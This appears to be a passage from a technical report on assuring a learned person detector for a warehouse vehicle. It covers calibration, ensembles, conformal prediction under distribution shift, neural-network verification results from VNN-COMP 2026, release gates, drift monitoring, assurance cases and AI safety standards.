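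Flawed questions may explain part of this. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and seem to share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible causes of the confident errors it found in both GPT-4.1 and Claude models, though it compared the models on only 46 questions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) avoids answer keys by using forecasts of real events. Over 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable for both models and people.

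These figures come from language models answering questions, so they are weak evidence of how often two person detectors would miss the same worker. Still, they are a reason not to assume by default that the detectors fail independently. Pairing a camera with a laser scanner seems better than pairing two cameras that use different neural networks, because a camera and a scanner respond to different properties of the scene.

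### Outputs that a small program can check

Guards work best when an output is hard to produce but easy to check. Suppose a learned planner proposes a delivery route with 40 stops. A short program can confirm that the route includes every stop and avoids closed aisles. It can't easily confirm that the route is the shortest, but a longer one only wastes time.

Machine-checked mathematical proofs are the clearest example of a guard on a model's output. A person writes the theorem in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and a model writes a candidate proof in the same language. A small conventional program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the whole proof if any step doesn't.

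The kernel can check a proof without information about how the model found it or how often the model is wrong. If 99 of the model's 100 attempts are invalid, the kernel rejects those 99, and the team loses only some computing time. Nobody has to estimate the model's failure rate from thousands of tests, because the kernel checks every proof that anyone will use. The kernel could have a bug, and a model that makes millions of attempts might trigger it by chance, but the kernel is a small program, so engineers can review it or write a second one to check the same proofs.

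The kernel checks the proof only against the theorem as written. If the theorem assumes a dry floor, a valid proof that the vehicle always stops in time doesn't show that it will do so on a wet one.

A small program cannot check perception in this way. When the detector reports an empty aisle, there is no chain of steps to follow, so checking the report means looking for people again.

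## Uncertainty estimates and mathematical proof

Even so, the team can learn more about the detector than its miss rate, either by having it output an uncertainty estimate with each answer or by proving how the network behaves on a whole range of pictures at once.

### Calibration

The detector already gives each box a score from 0 to 1, and it is tempting to read 0.95 as a 95% chance that the box contains a person. That is right only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. To check this, the team groups the boxes from its labeled test pictures by score and counts how many contain a person:

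| Average score | Boxes | Boxes with a person | Share with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| 0.75 | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 1,760 | 88% |

This detector is overconfident at every level. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of boxes at each level, is about 7.7 percentage points.

The usual repair is to fit a correction on a separate set of labeled pictures, so that the system reports 0.88 where the network gives 0.95. This takes little effort, but it doesn't help when the detector draws no box around a person, because there is no score to correct. Calibrated scores can also be uninformative. About 81% of the boxes in the table contain a person, so a detector that scored every box 0.81 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help tell people from pallets.

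High scores are the hardest to check. To show with 95% confidence that boxes scored 0.999 are wrong at most once in 1,000, the team needs 2,995 such boxes without an error, as many as for the miss rate. The team must also repeat the check after retraining and during use, because calibration can decline, as it did in the hospital systems Kopanitsa followed.

### Ensembles

A single score doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from a poor picture or from gaps in the training data (epistemic uncertainty). Comparing the scores of an ensemble, several detectors trained on the same task from different random starting weights, gives some indication. The detectors tend to agree on pictures like those in the training data and are more likely to differ on unfamiliar ones. If five detectors score a shape 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the average of 0.62 suggests mild uncertainty, but the wide spread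 suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer.

Five detectors take five times as much training and computing as one. If one needs 30 milliseconds per picture, running five in turn takes 150 milliseconds. That is too slow for a camera that takes ten pictures a second, so the vehicle needs more hardware. The team doesn't need five times as many tests, because it can test the combined answer.

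Agreement within the ensemble is weaker evidence than disagreement, because detectors trained on the same pictures may make the same mistakes.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns scores into a set of possible answers with a guarantee attached. Suppose a classifier assigns each object in the aisle a probability of being a person, a trolley or a pallet. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, then works like this:

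1. The team trains the classifier and leaves it unchanged from then on.
2. It collects 500 labeled pictures that it didn't use for training. These are the calibration cases.
3. For each one, it computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier gave the right answer little weight.
4. It sorts the 500 scores. For a 95% target it multiplies 501 by 0.95, which gives 475.95, and rounds up. The 476th smallest score is the threshold.
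5. For a new picture, it computes the same score for every possible label and keeps each label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the 476th smallest score is 0.92, any label with a probability of at least 0.08 goes into the set. If the classifier gives a new object 0.84 for pallet, 0.12 for person and 0.04 for trolley, the set contains "pallet" and "person". The team can have the vehicle brake whenever "person" is in the set, so it would brake here even though "pallet" is far more probable.

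The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 95%, provided that the 500 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that all orders of arrival are equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 501 possible ranks, so the chance that it is among the lowest 476 is 476/501, or just over 95%. Random, independent pictures from one unchanging warehouse meet this condition, but fifty pictures each of ten people followed by a picture of an eleventh person do not.

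This argument holds even for a poor classifier, but the prediction sets will be larger. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, a 2026 paper on failures of the method, warns that the sets can become uninformative when the model is inaccurate or overconfident. For example, the vehicle would never move if every set contained "person".

The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the team might have drawn. For any particular calibration set of 500 cases, the coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the right label) will usually be between 93% and 97%.

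The difference matters more for strict targets. For a target of 99.9%, conformal prediction works with as few as 999 cases, using the largest score as the threshold. But there is then a 37% chance that the true error rate is above 1 in 1,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, the team needs 2,995 cases, so the method doesn't reduce the number of cases the sample-size formula requires.

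### Fog in the cold store

The guarantee also averages over all kinds of pictures. Suppose the warehouse has a cold store, where fog forms whenever someone opens the door, and 4% of pictures are foggy. If the set contains the right label in 97% of clear pictures but only 47% of foggy ones, the overall coverage is

0.96 × 97% + 0.04 × 47% = 95%

The coverage guarantee holds, but in fog the prediction set is wrong more than half the time. If the door later sticks open and 20% of pictures are foggy, overall coverage drops to 87%.

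*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in the mix of diagnoses can have the same effect as fog. The method met its coverage target on ordinary test images, but fell below it when the researchers resampled those images to change how common each diagnosis was. They recommend weighting the calibration cases to match the expected mix, or collecting new ones wherever the system is used.

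The team can also calibrate each condition separately. With 500 pictures for each of 20 conditions, it needs 10,000 labeled pictures, which take about 83 hours to label. A separate threshold for fog restores the guarantee there, but probably by including "person" in most of the sets for foggy pictures, so the vehicle would stop often.

### Coverage when the data changes

A larger change can make the guarantee worthless. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) examines models that predict chronic kidney disease. Their conformal sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, but did so only 22% to 25% of the time on patients from a different hospital database. Two of the models gave a single answer for almost every patient, which looks decisive, but with coverage of about 24%, that answer was wrong for roughly three quarters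 of them.

The paper recommends using such a drop as an alarm because an operator can easily understand a fall from 97% to 22%. But measuring coverage requires the correct answers, and in the warehouse somebody would have to label new pictures to get them.

Detectors of distribution shift don't need labels, but they may not reveal how serious a shift is. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), three standard detectors flagged a shift in all eight tasks, but their readings had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage. A model's reliance on its single most important input was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.85 with the severity of failure across 16 tasks. The team can measure this reliance before deployment. A detection model that relies on orange vests would probably do badly on this measure.

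*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) presents one correction, which recalibrates on unlabeled pictures from the new setting, using labels based on the model's own predictions. On three standard sets of small images, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger.

*C-GRPO* (2026) reports a test of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. The researchers trained and calibrated it for 88% coverage on school mathematics problems, then tested it on other subjects. Coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new questions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. A distance of 0.3 could therefore lower coverage from 88% to 58%. In the test, coverage stayed well above this kind of lower limit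 even on very hard science questions. That is mildly encouraging, but the limit falls as the new questions differ more from the old ones, so a model can stay above it and still miss the 88% target.

### Stating a property to prove

Unlike these methods, which all rely on samples, mathematical proof can cover a whole range of inputs. A neural network is a long but exact calculation, so a tool can work out which outputs are possible across that range.

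The most common property is local robustness. It says that no small change to a particular picture changes the answer. Let *a* be a picture of a person, *x* any other picture, *ε* the largest change allowed in each colour value, and *f*(*x*, *k*) the network's score for label *k*. The property is:

if |*xᵢ* − *aᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every colour value *i*, then *f*(*x*, person) > *f*(*x*, *k*) for every other label *k*

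Testing can't cover this range, because even tiny changes to a picture can combine in far too many ways.

### Bounds through two neurons

The simplest method of proof is interval bound propagation. It starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron could then have.

Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

- first neuron = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)
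- second neuron = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)
- output = first neuron − second neuron − 0.45

An output above zero means "person". For a picture with *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.4, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.45 = 0.35. The table gives the bounds when each input can change by up to 0.05 and by up to 0.1.

| | *ε* = 0.05 | *ε* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| *x*₂ | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
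| First neuron | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| Second neuron | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Output | 0.15 to 0.55 | −0.05 to 0.65 |

With the smaller change, the output is always above zero, which proves the property. With the larger change, the lower bound is −0.05, so the tool can't determine whether the property holds. It does hold, since the lowest output for any allowed input is 0.15. The bound is too low because it combines the first neuron's lowest value, which requires *x*₁ to be 0.4, with the second neuron's highest value, which requires *x*₁ to be 0.6.

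Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem. The tool divides the range of *x*₁ in half and calculates the bounds again:

- For *x*₁ from 0.4 to 0.5, the first neuron is at least 0.7 and the second at most 0.2, so the output is at least 0.05.
- For *x*₁ from 0.5 to 0.6, the first neuron is at least 0.8 and the second at most 0.3, so the output is again at least 0.05.

Both halves are safe, which proves the property for the whole range. If a half had remained undecided, the tool would have split it again and searched for a counterexample, meaning an allowed input that gives the wrong answer.

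Tools can also split the problem into cases by whether each neuron is on or off, but thirty undecided neurons can produce more than a billion cases. Better tools therefore start with tighter bounds. Linear bound propagation, for example, tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs, so it can account for *x*₁ appearing in both neurons.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare these tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The problems came in 24 sets, up from 16 the previous year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural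 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives its results on six of the 24 sets.

| Network's task | Weights | Time limit per property | Properties | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
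| Advise aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Classify small photographs (transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Classify small photographs (residual networks) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Classify large photographs | 138 million | 1,200 seconds on average | 18 | 18 | 0 |

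Difficulty depends on more than a network's size. The tool proved every property of the largest network, probably partly because some of those properties let only a few pixels change, but it proved none for the much smaller networks that recognise traffic signs. The 94% is also a poor guide to results on an ordinary network, because each set's organisers chose the problems. For the residual networks, they had removed the properties that a simple method could already prove.

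The closest match to the warehouse is a simplified version of YOLO, a well-known object detector. Each property requires at least one box to keep identifying the same object, with enough confidence, under any small change to the picture. The winner proved 66 of the 72 properties. But the network's input pictures are only 52 by 52 pixels, and a picture from the vehicle's camera has about 114 times as many values.

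Engineers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. Kaulen supplied a set of such networks for small photographs. One classified 57% of unaltered photographs correctly, and the verification tool α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 35% when each colour value could change by up to 8 on a scale of 255. The leading networks in RobustBench classify more than 90% of unaltered photographs correctly, but that benchmark tests their resistance to attack without proving it.

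Verification tools also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one such answer. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, while the winner proved 123. ACT's result could be a real advance, but that set offers little chance of catching a false proof because its designers had removed most properties with known counterexamples. ACT also made ten errors on other sets.

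Ladner and colleagues would eventually like tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as a proof assistant's kernel does for mathematics. Checking these proofs would be more reassuring than trusting the tool, especially as the developers of the runner-up, Vibecheck, created it in two months with Claude Code, although it gave no wrong answers in the main track.

### What the proof leaves open

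A robustness proof shows only that a detector's answer stays the same under small changes to one picture. Somebody still has to decide what the right answer for that picture is. If the detector misses a visitor in a grey coat, a tool might well prove that it also misses her under every such change.

The proof also covers only a small region around each picture. Suppose the property allows each colour value to change by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Dimming the lights by 30% lowers a value from 200 to 140, far outside that region. A person stepping to the side moves their whole outline across the picture, which can also change many values by more than 2.

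Some properties describe physical changes instead. One set in the competition covers a camera that moves or turns slightly indoors, and the winner proved 93 of the set's 100 properties. In that set, the camera may move by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. At top speed, the warehouse vehicle covers that distance in 5 millionths of a second and travels 20 centimetres between pictures.

Proofs can establish much more when the inputs are a few quantities with a clear meaning. The aircraft networks have five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, so an engineer can state a property for a range of encounters. The vehicle's learned planner is similar, so the team could try to prove that it never proposes to speed up when the nearest object is within the braking threshold, for every speed up to 2 metres per second. The proof would still rely on the measured distance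 being right.

### Two views of verified AI

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) sets out a programme for building AI systems that engineers can prove correct against mathematical requirements. Because it is hard to write such a requirement for a perception module that distinguishes humans from other objects, the paper proposes specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, engineers can require a vehicle to keep a minimum distance from every object, which doesn't mention any learned component.

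The system's surroundings pose a similar problem. In conventional verification, an engineer can allow for more behaviour than is possible and still get a useful proof, but in city traffic this would produce too many false alarms. One proposal is for the system to identify the assumptions its proof depends on and monitor them while it runs. In the warehouse, one assumption would be that the floor is dry.

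*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) concludes that existing work "cannot actually achieve provable guarantees" for such systems. Tools for proving robustness can handle only limited numbers of neurons or changing inputs, and many of the properties that matter have no formal specification. The paper also argues that a conventional program might be perfect, and an assessor can reason about the chance that it is, whereas failures of a learned model are so easy to find that perfection seems out of reach.

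They propose statistical guarantees instead. They analyse the system as a whole first, then the learned components in detail. Their basic measure is the chance of failure on a random input, weighted by how often each input occurs in use. This is the miss rate from the warehouse tests, so their approach needs the same large samples and knowledge of operating conditions.

The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Seshia and colleagues also call for probabilistic methods, and both groups want to analyse the whole system. Since 2023, tools have proved some properties of a network with 138 million weights, so the limit on size looks less severe than Bensalem and colleagues suggested. Their point about missing specifications still stands, because faster tools don't supply specifications.

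As with guards, specifying the whole system helps most when the requirement concerns something an ordinary sensor can measure, such as distance. If the system must keep farther from people than from pallets, the proof again depends on recognising people. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of 30 specialists, still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

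### Work saved and work added

For the warehouse team, the balance looks roughly like this:

| Method | Work it saves | Work it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Some review, if people check only the doubtful boxes | A new check of the scores after every retraining |
| Ensemble of five | Some labeling, because disagreements help the team choose which new pictures to label | Five times the training and computing |
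| Conformal prediction | Setting thresholds by trial and error | About 4 hours of labeling for each condition, repeated after retraining |
| Robustness proofs for the detector | Tests with very small changes to known pictures | Computing, and perhaps special training that lowers accuracy |
| Proofs about the planner | Many tests of its commands at different speeds and distances | Writing the properties and checking the tool |

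The proofs can take a lot of computing time. If the detector needs up to five minutes per picture, which was the time limit for the simplified YOLO, 10,000 test pictures would occupy one machine for up to five weeks. The team retrains the detector every month, so it would need several machines to finish before the next version arrives.

Only the planner gets anything like the advantage of the braking rule. For the detector, the team still has to collect its 2,995 encounters.

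## Evidence kept up over the life of the system

The team retrains the detector every month, so it has to gather new evidence each time to decide whether the new version is fit for release, and keep monitoring that version after release.

### One retrained detector, from data to release

Suppose the team adds 2,000 pictures of wheelchair users to the 50,000 it used before. Before training starts, ordinary code checks that every file opens, that every box lies inside its picture, and that nobody in the training pictures also appears in the test pictures. The code also compares the new pictures with the old ones. If the average blue value has risen from 90 to 110, the camera's manufacturer may have corrected the yellow tint. The comparison lets the team catch this unstable data dependency before the detector learns from a mixture of tinted and untinted pictures.

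Training and test data can also be too alike or too different, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Good results on test data that nearly match the training data are weak evidence of how the model will perform in unfamiliar conditions, while a model tested on very different data may fail without the testers learning much. Researchers are still developing measures of similarity. Under the guidebook's approach, experts judge, at least at first, whether the data match the conditions where the system will be used.

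The team then stores the data, the trained weights, the code and the settings together as one numbered release. The settings include the score threshold of 0.5 and the version of the camera's software. Storing everything together guards against correction cascades and outdated thresholds, because the test results hold only for the detector, tracker, correction model and threshold that the team tested together. If engineers could mix three versions of each of those four parts, they could build 81 combinations, of which the team might have tested three.

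The team tests each of the 20 operating conditions separately, because entanglement can make the detector worse at finding crouching people after the team adds examples of wheelchair users. The tests need empty aisles as well as people. In *Observations in Establishing AI Practices in Highly Regulated Environments*, Morales, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) report on several large, well-funded projects they observed over a number of years. The projects' test sets concentrated on examples of what the model should find, and a detector that drew a box in every picture would do well on such a set. Morales and colleagues also saw no integration tests. The warehouse team has to run the detector together with the tracker to notice detections that flicker.

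A release gate is a rule that blocks a new version unless its results meet stated limits. A gate that compares only error rates would pass the detector that fixed 70 errors and introduced 50, even if all 50 new errors involved crouching people. The gate would block that version if it also counted regressions in each condition.

The limit on new errors can't be zero. Suppose retraining on unchanged data causes new errors on ten test pictures on average, spread at random over the 20 conditions. If the gate allows two new errors per condition, it blocks about a quarter of these harmless releases. If it allows three, it blocks about 3%, but it also passes a detector that newly misses three wheelchair users. The team may want a stricter limit for some groups, and accept that it will block more harmless releases.

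Suppose the team adds pictures of crouching people, retrains the detector, and passes the gate. The new detector then runs in shadow, meaning it receives live pictures on all eight of the company's vehicles while the old detector still controls the brakes. This tests it with current camera software, lighting and clothing. If each vehicle meets 50 people a day, the fleet collects 2,995 encounters in about eight days, though many will involve the same few workers and so won't be independent. Someone reviews the encounters where the detectors disagree and those where only the laser scanner found something.

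Shadow running can't reveal feedback loops or undeclared consumers, because nothing acts on the shadow detector's output. To find them, the team must let the new detector control a few vehicles. Two vehicles that serve the same aisles are better than two scattered ones, because the lighting controller will then dim those aisles based only on the new detector's log. The two vehicles meet about 700 people in a week. The detector would have to miss about 1 person in 234 to have a 95% chance of at least one miss in that time, so a week's trial is better for finding unexpected interactions with other systems than for measuring the detector's miss rate.

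If something goes wrong, the team rolls back to the previous release. It has to restore the whole numbered set, because an old detector with a new correction model is another untested combination. The old evidence then applies again, as long as the warehouse hasn't changed. If the vehicles keep only pictures in which the detector found someone, the archive will lack pictures of people the new detector missed, even after rollback, so a feedback loop which that detector started can continue.

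### Watching for drift

Once the new detector is in use, the team can monitor its inputs, its outputs or its actual errors. The team can see input drift, such as lower average brightness, and output drift, such as more low scores, within a day and without labels. Neither shows whether the detector is missing people. The team needs true labels to find that out, and these arrive late because a person has to supply them. If the detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and somebody checks 50 random encounters a day, they will find a miss about every 20 days.

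Suppose that the detector usually gives 10% of people a score below 0.6. A simple drift statistic measures how far today's share is from the usual one, in standard errors:

*z* = (today's share − usual share) / √[usual share × (1 − usual share) / *n*]

With *n* = 400 people a day, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so a day with 13% low scores gives *z* = 2. The table shows what happens if dust on the lenses raises the true share of low scores to 13%.

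| Alarm limit | False alarms when nothing has changed | Average wait for an alarm after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| *z* = 2 (13% low scores) | One every 6 weeks | 2 days |
| *z* = 3 (14.5% low scores) | One every 2 years | 5 days |

Pooling a week's scores would catch the same rise about 98% of the time at the stricter limit, but only at the end of the week. A team that watches 20 statistics at the looser limit gets a false alarm about every two days, and people soon ignore alarms like that. In practice, false alarms are probably even more frequent, because one broken lamp affects everyone who walks past it.

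A true alarm shows only that something has changed. New coats might lower the scores without causing any misses, so someone has to look at the pictures before deciding what to do.

The projects that Morales and colleagues observed had no lasting performance monitoring for their deployed models and no process for retraining or replacing them. Restrictions on data and network connections explain some of this, so less restricted teams may do better.

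### The case against automatic retraining

Some teams connect a drift alarm to a pipeline that automatically retrains and releases the model. Automating the training, release and monitoring of models is called MLOps. In her 2021 talk, Ozkaya criticises pipelines that simply refit a model to newer data, because they treat the new data like the original data, keep the old settings, and contain no information about why the model performed as it did.

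Suppose dust on one vehicle's lens sets off the alarm. An automatic pipeline would retrain the model on the dusty pictures and install it on all eight vehicles, even though the lens only needed wiping. A data scientist would first compare the new pictures with the old ones and notice that the new ones all came from one vehicle.

The talk proposes building that work into the pipeline. Before retraining, the pipeline would compare production data with development data, then audit where the model did worse, how serious its misses were and whether new kinds of case have appeared. Finally, it would select and weight the data for the next version. The pipeline is partly meant to save data scientists' time, so it may offset some of the work it adds.

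### MLTE

SEI researchers also work on MLTE, an open-source process and set of tools for testing a learned component against the needs of its system. According to MLTE's *Machine Learning Test and Evaluation*, the process starts with a negotiation between the model's developers and the people who need the model. They record their agreement on a negotiation card, in terms specific enough to test. For the vehicle, one requirement might be that the detector, running on the vehicle's own computer, returns its boxes within 50 milliseconds for 99% of pictures.

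Developers first test whether the model beats an agreed baseline. If it does, they test it against the system's requirements, such as speed and memory. If the model fails a test, they may retrain it or renegotiate the requirement, which may have been unrealistic. MLTE keeps the test code, data and results, so the warehouse team could rerun the tests on next month's detector. According to MLTE's *Negotiation Card*, each requirement has an ID that links it to its test cases, so developers can more easily find the tests that a changed requirement affects.

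Lewis, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, list 30 qualities that developers can test in the learned component itself, including resource use, repeatability and robustness. They argue that testing is largely limited to accuracy and similar measures, but their survey of 22 practitioners only moderately supports this. Asked what people test or should test, the practitioners mentioned accuracy and related measures most often, but these made up only about 19% of the answers. More than half of the practitioners were unfamiliar with quality attributes or had only read about them.

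The US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center helped develop MLTE and uses it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Establishing the Practice of Integrated T&E for ML Capabilities* (2024) reports "very positive feedback and results", but the university also helped develop the tool.

### An assurance case for the vehicle

After a year of monthly releases, the team has thousands of test results, and somebody has to explain why they add up to a safe vehicle. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Suppose the claim is that, in this warehouse, the vehicle stops in time for at least 999 of every 1,000 people in its path. The argument is that this follows from four subclaims:

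| Subclaim | Evidence | What the evidence depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 1 person in 1,000 | 2,995 encounters without a miss | Detector, camera software, people and lighting |
| The tracker reports everyone the detector finds | Runs on recorded sequences of boxes | Tracker and detector |
| The braking rule brakes at the threshold | Tests and code review | Braking rule |
| The vehicle slows at 2 metres per second squared | Brake trials | Brakes, tyres and a dry floor |

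The argument also assumes that nothing else has to go right. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call this assumption a side claim in *Assurance 2.0*. They want each step in an argument to be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims and the side claim are true, the main claim must be true. This makes gaps easier to find.

A doubt that would overturn the case is called a defeater. Here, the defeater is the worker who steps out from behind a rack 1.5 metres ahead. The vehicle can hit him even if all four subclaims are true, so the side claim is false. The team could limit the speed near the ends of racks to 0.7 metres per second, which would bring the threshold to just under 1.5 metres. Or it could restrict the claim to people who appear at least 3 metres away, which would make the claim accurate but leave the worker in danger.

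Other defeaters concern the evidence. If the team collected all 2,995 encounters during the day shift, those encounters may not support a claim about the night shift. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of doubt an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a run of recorded misses.

### Marking the stale parts

If every item of evidence lists the versions it depends on, a program can mark the stale items after a change. When the team retrains the detector, the evidence for the first two subclaims goes stale. The other half of the table still holds, but it took less work to produce than the stale half, which the team can replace only by collecting 2,995 new encounters.

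The program can follow only the dependencies that somebody has listed. If the company polishes the floor, the program marks the brake trials as stale but not the detector's encounters, even though reflections from the floor may now change the boxes the detector draws.

The old detector's clean record might seem to count for something. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest weighing evidence by how well it separates the claim from its opposite, and one measure they describe is

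weight = [P(*e* | claim true) − P(*e* | claim false)] / [P(*e* | claim true) + P(*e* | claim false)]

where P(*e* | claim true) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. A detector that misses 1 person in 58,000 has a 95% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a miss, and one just over the limit has a 5% chance. The weight of a clean run is then (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9. The old detector's clean run is equally probable whether or not the new detector meets the limit, so its weight is zero.

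Bloomfield and Rushby reach zero in a similar example, where engineers had checked a test oracle on the previous version of a system and the requirements had since changed slightly. Zero may be too harsh for the detector, since a model trained on mostly the same pictures will often resemble its predecessor, but the team would have to show that it does. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to numbers.

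More recent work makes this upkeep part of the case. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, divide assurance into preparation, establishment and maintenance, and say a system can be declared assured only if its assurance is maintained. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, write that a traditional case stays largely unchanged until the next design change or certification, whereas a case for AI needs continual updates from testing and monitoring. But if a supplier changes a hosted model unannounced, nothing shows that the evidence about the language model's explanations is out of date.

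### Confirmation bias and the reply to it

People who write an assurance case want it to succeed, so they may notice the evidence that supports it and overlook the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this criticism. They add that outside reviewers are a good defence but are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end.

They respond by making the authors argue against their own case throughout. The authors must consider how well each piece of evidence would fit the opposite claim, search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. They can also write a countercase, a full argument that the system is not acceptable. This gives a reviewer something to check, because a short list of doubts looks suspicious. But a team can still list only the doubts it knows how to answer. Having different people write the countercase would probably help more than any rule about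 its format.

### Standards and their status in 2026

Many conventional safety standards assign each safety function a safety integrity level according to risk and list measures for engineers to apply at that level. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue that this approach is poorly suited to learned components. The strictest level has a target of 1 failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, whereas models for common classification tasks misclassify between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 inputs, even after many of the usual precautions.

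They propose assurance cases instead, partly because anyone writing one has to state its assumptions. If a system uses an infrared camera to detect workers, for example, one assumption is that their body heat is detectable through their clothes, so the operator may have to restrict what they wear.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products whose third edition dates from 2023, also relies on a safety case. It calls for companies to measure during operation whether the case's claims still hold, but it sets no maximum failure rate.

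ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. An August 2024 draft had separate clauses on data and on the design and development of AI systems, so it adds work that a standard for ordinary code wouldn't require. ISO is at an early stage of developing a full series. The proposal for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements, dates from March 2026, and ISO registered a part on vocabulary as a project in October.

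ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), applies beyond vehicles. It describes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions (such as the warehouse's laser scanner) that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The report was still current in August 2026, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will go further by setting requirements, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The part with examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

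In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance that adds "learning assurance" to its usual checks on software development. Applicants must justify their data, their training process and the trained model's behaviour within defined operating conditions. The guidance doesn't cover models that continue to learn in service. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE began work on a joint standard in 2019.

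### The US Defense Department's guidebook

The Department of Defense wrote its February 2025 guidebook for government teams that test systems during development. The guidebook treats AI made of hand-written rules as "just software" that needs no new test methods. For machine learning, it says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many components and calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past".

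The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Standard test plans can miss failures that lie between the tested points. Testers can look for these failures by using the result of each test to choose the next one. The guidebook also recommends that teams keep test data from the whole history of a system.

These are recommendations. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explain that the Department of Defense's instructions and manuals set its requirements, while guidebooks add detail, and they invited people to help with a second version. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) already sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems. For testing during development, the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* still described formally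 approved policy as "not yet available" in May 2026. Its companion, the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), also recommends iterative testing and ongoing validation.

The greatest change from conventional practice may come after release, when test teams, tools and facilities that a conventional programme might have cut back or closed have to stay in place because the model or its surroundings may change. The Department of Defense expects the wider evaluation to raise costs and lengthen schedules, but methods for estimating either are outside the scope of its guidebook.

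## How much extra effort has been measured

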